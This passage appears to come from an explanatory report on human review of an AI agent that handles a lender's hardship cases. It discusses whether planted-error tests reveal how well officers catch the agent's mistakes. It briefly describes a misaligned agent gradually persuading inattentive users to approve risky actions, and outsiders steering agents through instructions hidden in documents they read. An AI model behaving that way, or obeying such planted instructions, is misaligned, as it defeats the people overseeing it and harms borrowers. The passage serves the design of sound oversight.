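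The 1% estimate for documents assumes a fairly steady error rate, but an agent's mistakes can also start suddenly. For example, a software update could make the agent misread every benefit letter from one afternoon onward. Checking 15 documents a day would reveal that sooner than checking 300 at the end of the month.

An agent's actions change the case that the human reviews, whereas the AI's score in MASAI could not change the mammogram. For example, if an agent sends a borrower a letter with the wrong deadline, the borrower may send nothing. The officer then sees a borrower who failed to respond, so the file supports the referral because of the agent's own mistake.

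Agents can also make errors that are unusually hard to catch. Feng and colleagues suggest that a misaligned agent, whose objectives conflict with the user's, could gradually persuade inattentive users to approve risky actions. IMDA warns that outsiders can manipulate agents through instructions hidden in material the agents read, and a hardship agent constantly reads documents from strangers. Random planted errors are probably easier to spot than errors designed to look right, so the measured catch rate could be too optimistic.

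Finally, an agent may not stay the same long enough to test. The lender needs ten months to collect 30 planted referrals, and its supplier may replace the underlying model several times before then. The officers' results would still be useful if the new model made similar mistakes, but the lender would have to check that too.
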